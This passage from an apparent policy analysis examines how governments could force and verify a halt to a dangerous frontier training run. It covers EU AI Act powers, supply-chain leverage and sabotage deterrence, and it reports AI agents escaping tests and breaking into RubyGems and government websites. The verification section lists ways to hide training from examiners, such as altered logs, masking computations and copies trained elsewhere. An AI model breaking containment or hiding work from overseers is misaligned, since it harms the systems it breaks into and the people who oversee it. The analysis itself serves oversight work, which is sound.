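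Other differences make a halt harder to obtain. The Pentagon could get what it needed from another supplier, so its ban partly solved the problem. Officials who fear a particular training run gain nothing by buying a rival's model, because the run will continue. The developer would also lose ground to its competitors by halting.

The September ruling strengthens one threat officials might use. According to Mondaq's summary, the majority based its finding of risk partly on how Anthropic trains Claude, even though the company cannot access the model once the military has it. If the ruling stands, the Pentagon may be able to exclude a developer's products because it distrusts the training behind them. But the law covers what the department buys, and officials would have to explain why one dangerous run made a company's other models unsafe for military use.

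## Pressure from foreign governments

A foreign government has to put pressure on an American developer through access to its own market, control over supplies the developer needs or, if it is a powerful rival, the threat of sabotage. It cannot send officers to a data centre in Texas, and the developer's managers can usually ignore its summons if they stay in the United States.

### The European market

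The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they were trained. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and has had the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has it.

The main powers are in Articles 92, 93 and 101 of the Commission's official text. Article 91 covers the requests for information that normally precede their use.

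| Article | What the Commission may do | Condition or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Test a model, itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary | The developer's information was insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Ask a developer to obey the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To ask for a systemic risk to be reduced, it needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
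| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more | The developer gets a hearing, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

The measures in Article 93 are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. Under the same article, if a developer offers commitments that would reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This lowers q, the chance of punishment after compliance, because the developer knows which commitments will satisfy the Commission.

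#### Whether the act reaches a model in training

The strongest measures in Article 93 concern a model's availability in Europe, so a developer that withdraws a model from the market can still train the next one. A request to reduce a risk might affect training more directly. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the company has dealt with its safety problems. Of the seven demands listed earlier, this one burdens a developer least.

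The European Commission says developers have duties during training. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the Commission's guidelines, which treat a model's lifecycle as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run". The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a company must notify the Commission when developing a model with systemic risk.

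Critics reply that the act regulates products, so most of its powers apply only once a company has put a model on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have no clear consensus about models still in testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the act, wrote that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers also cite the act's exemption for research.

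Commission officials have since described their powers more narrowly than the guidelines might suggest. One said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless the model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (in Italian). On that reading, the Commission would have no power over a dangerous training run in the United States until the run affected something in Europe.

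The European Commission may find it easier to regulate a model that its developer already uses internally. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal use, but it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. However, the act's definition of putting a system into service refers to use in the EU, so the Commission would have a stronger case for regulating a model used by engineers in Dublin than one used only in San Francisco.

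#### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright and training data.

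According to Soares, the Commission also admitted that OpenAI had failed to report a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems. OpenAI and Anthropic later volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating both companies (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

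On 6 November the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, which had affected Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* (in Portuguese). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that officials had learned of some cases from the press. She thought that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026, in Portuguese). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

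By late November the Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation, an Article 93 measure or a fine in these cases. A month-long run that began on the day of the first requests would have ended in September. Understaffing may explain some of the delay, since the AI Office has about 125 staff and both Benifei and Pandit think it needs many more. The procedure is also slow by design, because the Commission has to gather information and test the model before it can demand that a developer reduce a systemic risk.

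The Commission is building secure test environments so that it can examine frontier models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) (in German). Uuk reports that three civil society groups, backed by researchers including Stuart Russell, want the Commission to use the act's full range of measures, up to fines and removal from the market. The groups also want it to check developers' reports of their computing power and test results.

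#### How much pressure a fine or a ban would create

At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $67 billion a year. A 3 per cent fine would be about $2 billion of that, compared with the $1.5 billion cost of the six-week hold in the earlier example. The hold would be worth its cost only if complying reduced the chance of the fine by about 75 percentage points. A fine imposed in 2026 would be much smaller, because the Commission would calculate it from 2025 revenue.

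Losing the European market would hurt the developer more. If European customers supplied a fifth of the $67 billion, a year's exclusion would cost about $13 billion in sales. Compliance would then be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of exclusion by only about 11 percentage points. Article 93 lets the Commission restrict or withdraw "the model", but it does not clearly let officials ban a company's safe products because they fear a different model that is still in training. A total ban would also hurt European businesses that depend on those products, so a developer might not believe the threat.

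The Commission could more plausibly threaten to bar the dangerous model from Europe once it is finished. In the earlier example, a successful model was worth $25 billion, and cancelling its training midway cost the developer $20 billion. If exclusion from Europe cut the model's value by a fifth, to $20 billion, cancellation would still cost 0.9 × $20 billion − $2.5 billion, or $15.5 billion. The developer would almost certainly finish the run and sell the model elsewhere.

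EU penalties over products already on the market can influence companies. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million for breaking competition rules for large technology platforms, and in September Google changed how it displays search results, according to etailment. The search engine was a finished product that Europeans used every day, so the Commission did not have to argue about whether its law applied.

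### Australia's inquiry

Australia has a grievance against OpenAI but much less leverage over it. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website, according to Florida's motion, and the Australian parliament has opened an inquiry into the company. A parliamentary committee can summon witnesses and documents, but it would struggle to enforce a summons against executives in California. It can also recommend new laws, but the government may ignore its recommendations.

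Australia's market gives it little extra leverage. If Australian customers supplied 2 per cent of a developer's $67 billion in annual revenue, losing all of them for a year would cost about $1.3 billion in sales. Even a developer certain that Australia would carry out its threat would rather lose those sales than accept a six-week hold costing $1.5 billion. Australia would do better to join a larger group of governments making the same demand. Its inquiry could still help them by putting evidence on the public record, particularly about damage that the developer has not disclosed.

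### Chips, equipment and data-centre sites

Several governments control parts of the supply chain for frontier training. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type. South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory the chips need.

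| Government | What it could withhold | When the developer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | New lithography machines and repairs to existing ones | Months or years later, as chip production suffered |
| Taiwan | Chips from TSMC | Months later, when the developer could not expand its clusters |
| South Korea | High-speed memory | Months later, for the same reason |
| United States, against a foreign developer | Chips, design software and equipment | Months later, or longer if the developer had a stockpile |
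| Any country hosting the data centre | Electricity, permits and access to the building | At once |

Cutting off the supply of new chips has little effect on a run in progress because the developer has already installed the chips it needs. Some will fail during the run, but too few to matter. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on a cluster of 16,384 chips. Many had causes other than chip failure, such as software bugs. Even if every interruption had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost less than 3 per cent of the cluster.

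A later run is more vulnerable. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and plans to finish its next run in 30 days using those and another 300,000 it expects to receive. If the new chips never arrive, the run would take about 120 days, unless the developer found more efficient methods or rented chips elsewhere.

American controls on exports to China show how long this delay can be. Nvidia designed the H800 chip to comply with rules the United States introduced in 2022. In October 2023, the United States banned sales of the chip to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek still used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, which it released in December 2024. The ban made it harder for Chinese developers to expand, but they kept the chips they already had.

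Supply threats are also hard to direct at one company. TSMC sells chips to Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies and developers, so a Taiwanese embargo would hit many businesses that had nothing to do with the dangerous run. It would also hurt TSMC and offend the country Taiwan relies on most for its defence. The Dutch government has a similar problem, since it would be using one of Europe's most valuable companies against a major ally. Each government's cost of enforcement, E, would probably be too high for its threat to seem credible unless that government feared a catastrophe.

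A country that hosts the data centre is in a much stronger position, because it can cut the power without the developer's consent. But the developer may have a copy of the last checkpoint elsewhere. A 10-terabyte checkpoint would take about 13 minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. Finding another cluster large enough to resume the run would be harder. Cutting the power would also give other developers a reason to build elsewhere, which could deter a government that had spent years trying to attract them.

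### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival states deter one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement known as MAIM. They compared it to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. They think the main powers are already in something like this position.

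The argument holds only if rival leaders fear that a project could endanger their country, either because the state behind it would become too powerful or because that state would lose control of its AI. They must also be able to discover the project through spying and disable it without unacceptable consequences for their own country. Both sides must know that these conditions hold.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider it impractical to protect a data centre from a determined rival. Existing above-ground data centres cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

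"Superintelligence Strategy" gives an example of an escalation ladder that rises from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres or power plants to wider hostilities. The paper says physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. To reduce the risk of war, it recommends that rivals explain the ladder to each other, build large data centres far from cities and avoid fortifying them. It also recommends keeping advanced chips away from reckless governments, since deterrence only works on leaders who weigh the consequences.

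#### From deterrence to compellence

MAIM is deterrence as long as the feared project has not begun, but a rival may discover a training run only once it is under way. If the rival then threatens sabotage unless the run stops, that is compellence, which usually requires a deadline and a believable assurance that stopping will prevent the sabotage. Most leaders would find publicly submitting to a foreign power far more humiliating than a company would find obeying its own regulator.

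Sabotage without a threat would be brute force rather than pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, so the victim of a cyberattack might blame an ordinary fault. That makes retaliation less likely, but a government that does not know it was attacked learns nothing about the consequences of continuing. A rival could try to solve this by announcing that it is prepared to sabotage dangerous runs, while keeping each attack secret. The victim might then suspect sabotage whenever a run failed, even if nobody had attacked it.

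The rival government would be threatening the developer's government, but the developer would lose the run. The developer cannot offer the rival much, because the rival would have little reason to trust a promise to stop if the developer's own government could order it to continue. The developer might therefore ask its government for protection, or for a pause that also applied to its competitors.

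#### Seeing the run and agreeing on a threshold

A state cannot deter what it cannot see. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals will have trouble judging one another's progress. Outsiders can count chips and estimate power use, but a developer with better methods may need less of both. Mistakes in the other direction would be dangerous too. Suppose one large run in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and spies recognise 70 per cent of these but also misread 10 per cent of ordinary runs. When they raise an alarm, the chance that it is correct is

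(0.05 × 0.7) ÷ (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.035 ÷ 0.13, or about 27 per cent

A state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a training run that posed no threat. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that the threat of sabotage gives rivals a reason to accept inspections. They also suggest that AI systems could examine a facility and report only whether it was following the rules. They call this speculative, and it would help only if rivals had arranged it before a crisis.

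Even with good intelligence, rivals need to agree on what they are looking for. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, argued that the proposal would need clearer limits to work as deterrence. These limits would have to be set early enough for a rival to notice a violation and respond. A "bid for dominance" is hard to recognise because the same training run might produce a helpful programming assistant or a system that automates AI research.

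Hendrycks and colleagues pay particular attention to an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems conduct AI research without people. This is a more definite event, but a rival that waited for it could have little time to act. In their example, a recursion that sped up research tenfold would compress a decade of progress into a year. If a rival took five weeks to confirm the recursion, the research would by then have advanced by nearly a year's worth of progress at the old speed.

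In a later reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued that deterrence does not require perfect knowledge or perfectly clear limits. The Cold War partly supports them, since nuclear powers often left it unclear what would provoke them. An unclear limit may persuade a cautious government to stop well short of it. But AI companies start large training runs far more often than nuclear powers provoke one another, and a company could exceed the limit without its government realising.

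#### Escalation and lasting damage

Under MAIM, a country would attack first to prevent harm that might never occur, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after a nuclear attack. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every area of thought. They think such a war is particularly plausible if states cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate their rivals.

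Hendrycks and colleagues want to contain this danger by relying on cyberattacks and making the steps of the escalation ladder clear in advance. That might prevent some misunderstandings, but the victim could still retaliate, since a government that loses a hundred-billion-dollar project may not accept its rival's view that the attack was proportionate. Leaders who foresee that reaction may be reluctant to attack, which would make their threats less credible.

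Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the first state to build AGI could completely dominate the others. If it could not, its rivals would have less to gain from stopping it. They might then prefer to catch up, which would make any threat they made to risk war over a single training run hard to believe.

Sabotage may also fail to stop a project for long. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, but Iran soon replaced them. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme. A developer with a surviving checkpoint could recover from some attacks within days, and its government might help it build the next cluster in secret.

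Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that fear of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections, after which they could develop AI more safely. On this view, even a temporary delay is useful if governments spend it negotiating. An attack that drives the project underground would be counterproductive.

#### Fear and trust in a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out the usual argument for racing as a game between two states. Each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. They reject this argument, partly because they think racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit.

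A threat of sabotage could change the incentives even for leaders who accept those numbers. Suppose it reduced the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2. A state that expected its rival to hold back would now prefer to hold back too, because mutual restraint would yield 3. But a state that expected its rival to race would still race, because racing would yield 2 and holding back would yield 0. The threat could therefore keep two states from racing if they trusted each other, but two suspicious states would also need some assurance about each other's plans.

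### Threats and warnings

Eric Drexler's essay *Coercive Cooperation* proposes that states push one another toward arrangements that would benefit both, such as weapons suited only to defence and ways to verify them. Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term effects of AI, thinks ignorance, institutional habit and mistrust may keep a government from accepting such a deal even when it would gain.

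Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* distinguishes threats from warnings. A government that makes a threat commits itself to a punishment it might otherwise prefer not to carry out, while one that gives a warning describes what it would do anyway or what the situation itself would bring about. A country that says it will defend its own territory is giving a warning. If it promises a nuclear strike in response to an attack on an ally, it is making a threat, and others may doubt that it would take such a risk.

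Under the earlier inequality, a government carries out a threat if E < B + F. A warning differs because E is already smaller than B, the direct benefit of acting. The government would act even if it had no reputation to protect, so it does not need to prove its resolve.

A European government could warn a developer that it will block network traffic from any cluster whose agents attack European hospitals. It would want to block that traffic whether or not the developer responded to the warning. If it instead said it would ban all the company's products unless one training run stopped, that would be a threat, because the ban would hurt its own citizens.

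Drexler thinks warnings can be more credible and less provocative than threats. But the recipient may not see the difference, especially since officials have an incentive to call a threat a warning. A true warning can also make matters worse. China could truthfully say it will speed up its own AI projects if American ones continue, and American officials might take that as a reason to go faster.

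Drexler is mainly concerned with the arms race as a whole and does not propose stopping particular training runs. His plan also depends on advanced AI making reliable defence possible, which many strategists would dispute. The distinction between threats and warnings is useful even if he is wrong about defence.

### Talks between the United States and China

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. The two governments planned another exchange by November. Neither is publicly known to have accepted a limit on any training run as a result.

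The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American developer's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. A quick explanation could stop them from retaliating, if they believed it. Beijing could also use the channel to demand privately that the developer halt the training run responsible. Washington could accept this more easily than a public ultimatum, because it could present the halt as its own decision.

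### The home government's response

A foreign demand may make the home government more protective of its developer. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the Commission announced its fine against Google, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". That dispute was about competition rather than AI, but Commission officials considering a large fine against OpenAI would still have to include possible American retaliation in E, the cost of enforcement. A developer that expects Washington to intervene will lower its estimate of p, the chance of punishment if it refuses.

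The United States can also withhold the models that European regulators want to examine. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export controls, and that an EU official admitted it could happen again. The Commission's right to request access is less useful if the developer's own government forbids the developer to comply.

American officials who privately want a run to stop may find it harder to say so once a foreign government has demanded the same thing, because their opponents could accuse them of taking orders from Brussels or Beijing. A developer could encourage this accusation by presenting a safety dispute as an attack on American industry.

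Foreign pressure can also strengthen people in the home country who already want a change. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. Putnam argued that both policies already had supporters at home, who might have failed without the international agreement.

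The EU hopes for something similar after the American midterm elections. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees a chance to discuss international rules with the new Congress, though she expects this to take time. Virkkunen is also pursuing the matter through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

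State investigators in the United States may be more useful allies in the short term. The Commission and California's attorney general both want to know how often OpenAI lost control of its agents. By comparing the company's answers, they could find out whether it had told either of them less than it knew.

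## Verifying the halt and ending the pressure

A developer that halts a training run cannot be sure that officials won't punish it anyway or return with another demand. The higher the probability it assigns to this (q in the earlier inequality), the less it expects to gain by complying. A government can sometimes lower q with better paperwork, which takes much less effort than making a bigger threat.

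### Why powerful governments struggle to reassure

Cebul and colleagues argue that a coercer's power makes its threats more believable but its promises less so. As Sechser had also argued, the target of a strong state expects further demands. They conclude that strong states need a reputation for restraint, which they earn by leaving alone the targets that comply.

In March 2018 they tested this on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the islands that Japan administers as the Senkakus, and threatened to harass US forces nearby if it refused. The researchers randomly varied which country had the stronger forces in the region. They also varied whether China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam to renegotiate it.

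When China was stronger, respondents' belief in its threat rose by about 0.45 points on a five-point scale, and their confidence that it would leave US forces alone after a concession fell by about 0.2. A record of restraint raised that confidence by about 0.35 points, had no measurable effect on belief in the threat, and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist. The effects are modest, and the respondents were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the results are only indirect evidence about company directors. But they suggest that a government can become more trustworthy without making its threats less credible.

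Greater power still helped China overall, because respondents initially gave its threat about an even chance of being carried out. Cebul and colleagues warn that extra power may backfire when a threat is already believable. If new powers raised p, the chance of punishment after refusal, from 0.4 to 0.6 and q, the chance of punishment after compliance, from 0.1 to 0.2, the gap between them would grow from 0.3 to 0.4. If p could rise only from 0.9 to 0.95 while q rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the gap would shrink from 0.4 to 0.35.

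Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls this trade-off the assurance dilemma and studies it in efforts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. Before Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003, he obtained assurances that Washington would not seek his removal. Eight years later the United States joined a military intervention against him. Whether or not the intervention broke the original promise, it gave other governments a reason to doubt later American assurances.

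AI developers may have particular reason for doubt. Cebul and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that targets are more afraid to concede when future disputes are likely to resemble the current one. Frontier developers train one model after another, so a company that halts one run can expect officials to remember the concession when it starts the next.

*Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus, 2017) makes a more limited case for assurances. In its model, threats are useful in most disputes because they help a state get better terms. Assurances are necessary only when the two sides would otherwise fight, either because they value a compromise too little or because power is shifting between them. By this reasoning, a short hold needs less reassurance than a demand for a permanent veto over training, because the veto would weaken the developer in every later dispute.

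The model assumes that leaders suffer politically at home for breaking public assurances, but some leaders break them anyway. Kydd and McManus discuss false assurances in connection with the Sudetenland crisis of 1938. Hitler called the Sudetenland, a part of Czechoslovakia, his last territorial demand in Europe, then occupied Prague six months later.

For a developer, q combines several separate fears. Let a be the chance that officials wrongly conclude that it cheated, b the chance that another agency punishes it anyway, and c the chance that a later official goes back on the deal. If these are independent,

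q = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)

If each is 10 per cent, q is about 0.27. In the earlier example, where p is 0.4 and the threat is $10 billion, the developer would refuse a six-week hold costing $1.5 billion. Reliable records that cut a to 2 per cent would lower q to about 0.21, and the developer would comply.

### Promises that can outlast an official

A government can offer a developer at least five kinds of assurance. Their value depends partly on who has the power to withdraw them.

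| Assurance | What the developer fears without it | What a later official could do |
|---|---|---|
| Written conditions for lifting the hold | Officials keep adding requirements | Rewrite an agency letter, but not a court-approved settlement |
| Expiry date | The hold continues because nobody ends it | Impose a new hold |
| Equal treatment of rivals | Competitors overtake it | Exempt a favoured company, unless a law forbids it |
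| Protection of trade secrets | Its methods reach competitors | Relax the agency's handling rules, though not the criminal law |
| Independent review | Officials judge their own case | Dismiss a panel that the agency created, but not a court |

A government promise in a letter or speech is the easiest commitment to make and to abandon. A contract is stronger because the developer can sue for damages if the government breaks it, although damages may not restore the developer's lead. If the dispute is in court, the two sides can ask the judge to approve a settlement as an order. A new attorney general who wanted to change the order would have to persuade the judge that circumstances had changed.

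Some assurances are almost impossible to reverse. If officials have threatened to pursue a lawsuit, they can dismiss it "with prejudice", which prevents their agency from bringing the same claim again. Other agencies and the states could still sue.

Trade secrets need protection before an inspection because a leak can't be undone. A federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year. The developer can reduce the risk further by having examiners read sensitive records on its own machines and leave with only their conclusions.

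The government's actions in 2026 give developers mixed evidence of its restraint. Anthropic's models returned to the market after the June directive, but President Trump ordered agencies to drop the company's products before the Pentagon's deadline had passed.

### Checking that the run has stopped

Officials also need proof that the developer has complied. No single record is enough, because each can miss something that another would catch.

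| Evidence | What it can detect | What it can miss | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and chip records | When the named job stopped and what replaced it | A renamed job, altered logs or an undeclared cluster | The size, timing and efficiency of the developer's experiments |
| Power use | A cluster that has gone idle or started up again | Training on a site that is also busy with other work | The site's total capacity |
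| Checkpoint records | Whether the model that resumes is the one that stopped | A copy trained elsewhere | Little from a file's fingerprint, but nearly everything from the weights |
| Staff testimony | Secret projects and instructions to mislead examiners | Work known only to a few loyal employees | Research plans and unfinished ideas |
| Embedded evaluators | Decisions and changes of plan as they happen | Meetings and systems outside their access | Potentially all of the above |

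An examiner can compare the job records with readings from the chips, which show how heavily each chip is being used. If the records list 20,000 chips as idle but the readings show them running at full power, the discrepancy needs an explanation.

Power readings are harder to falsify when they come from the electricity company. If a cluster draws 140 megawatts during training and 30 when idle, a sudden drop to 30 shows that the work has stopped. But if the developer switches the chips to serving customers, the site may still draw 130 megawatts, and no one can tell from the meter alone whether some of the chips are training a model. Large runs can produce a recognizable pattern in the readings, because thousands of chips start and pause together. Meta's engineers reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3. A developer could hide such swings by running meaningless calculations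 on the waiting chips.

An examiner can verify that a checkpoint hasn't changed, without seeing the weights, by using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one weight changes the string. The examiner records the hash when the hold begins and compares it with the hash of the checkpoint from which training resumes. A match rules out hidden training of that file, but the developer could still have trained a copy and learned from the results.

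Staff may know about such a copy. If 20 engineers knew and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of telling an examiner, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. But their decisions would not be independent, because colleagues influence one another, and employees who own shares in the company have a reason to keep quiet. Private interviews and legal protection for whistleblowers would make disclosure more likely.

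### Work that moves elsewhere

Proof that R-17, the imaginary run in the model demand, has stopped does not show that its developer has stopped equivalent work. The developer could spread the work across smaller runs, move it to another site or let another company do it.

To find work hidden in smaller runs, an examiner has to account for all the developer's chips. A company with 100,000 chips has about 101 million chip-hours available in six weeks. If its records account for 97 per cent of them, about three million remain unexplained. That is slightly more than the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model, and a frontier developer's newer chips could do considerably more work in the same time.

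Work that a developer has fully explained may still substitute for the halted run. Small experiments can teach researchers how to train the large model better when the hold ends. Amodei expects this of the research that Anthropic exempted from its own delay. Officials could forbid such experiments, but that would also stop some of the research needed to fix the danger. A more practical rule would limit the computing power available for experiments and require the developer to describe the purpose of each large one.

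Detecting work at another site requires evidence from suppliers. A cloud company can confirm how many chips it rented to the developer and when, which makes it harder for the developer to leave a cluster off the list, but the company may not know what the chips were computing. An examiner would need to trace code and checkpoints copied to the site, and the trail could end at a foreign data centre whose owner declined to help.

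The developer's records are least useful if another company takes over the work. A rival might hire the engineers or develop the same dangerous training method independently. The public would then be no safer, even if the halted company had complied fully. Only a hold that also covered the rival would prevent this, although officials could reasonably start with one company if the danger came from a fault in its systems.

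### What outsiders could see by late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had the deepest publicly known access to Anthropic's training, which it had built up over about a year. For a 2025 review of one of the company's risk reports, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed important employees. After reviewing the February 2026 report, METR (2026) published an updated assessment and expected Anthropic to change the public version accordingly.

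METR's most detailed investigation, from 12 August to 29 October, examined how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let it interview staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) (in Spanish). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

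Some of what METR learned would also help verify a halt. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR could say when Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, the last of them in September and October. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR, an outside group, had therefore seen enough to date completed runs and follow overall computing power. But it was not looking for hidden runs, and it knew the models only by codenames that differed from the company's internal ones. An examiner checking a halt would need the internal codenames to match the models with job records.

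Outsiders could not check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a serious reason, though a company with something to hide could also give it. A government could have its own examiner review the full evidence in confidence.

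#### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) said that such evaluators could watch models develop during training, follow decisions and talk to staff, but that no standards yet existed for what they should see or how they should report it.

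Anthropic began giving a METR team this kind of access in October, separately from the investigation of its research speed. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's internal design). Knowing the architecture would matter little for confirming that a job had stopped, but it could help an examiner recognise the same model under another name.

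Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company cannot share with everyone. This information would show whether Anthropic had halted a run, so the public would have to rely on the evaluators' word.

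OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the groups will have access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires. Goodfire's work includes monitoring training runs. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, but cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Zvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

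METR's presence in both companies could help officials find out whether work had moved from one to the other, if its confidentiality terms allowed it to compare the two. But the companies choose their evaluators, who work under agreements with them. To rely on the evaluators during a compulsory hold, officials would need written rights to their findings. Employees might then speak less freely, knowing that an evaluator could report them to the government.

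#### Proof of a halt and proof of safety

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about risks from advanced AI, doubts that evaluators can verify much about safety yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies seldom make claims an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. She still considers outside checks valuable, but wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop better standards.

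Her objection applies more to ending a hold than to checking that one has begun. Several kinds of evidence can show whether a job is running, but experts who have seen the same data may disagree about whether a model is safe enough to train further. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

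The conditions for lifting a hold should therefore concern a specific fault, as in the model demand. A precise number can still mislead. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 flaws in its internal systems by the end of November. An examiner could check that total without learning how many serious flaws remained.

### When developers pause together

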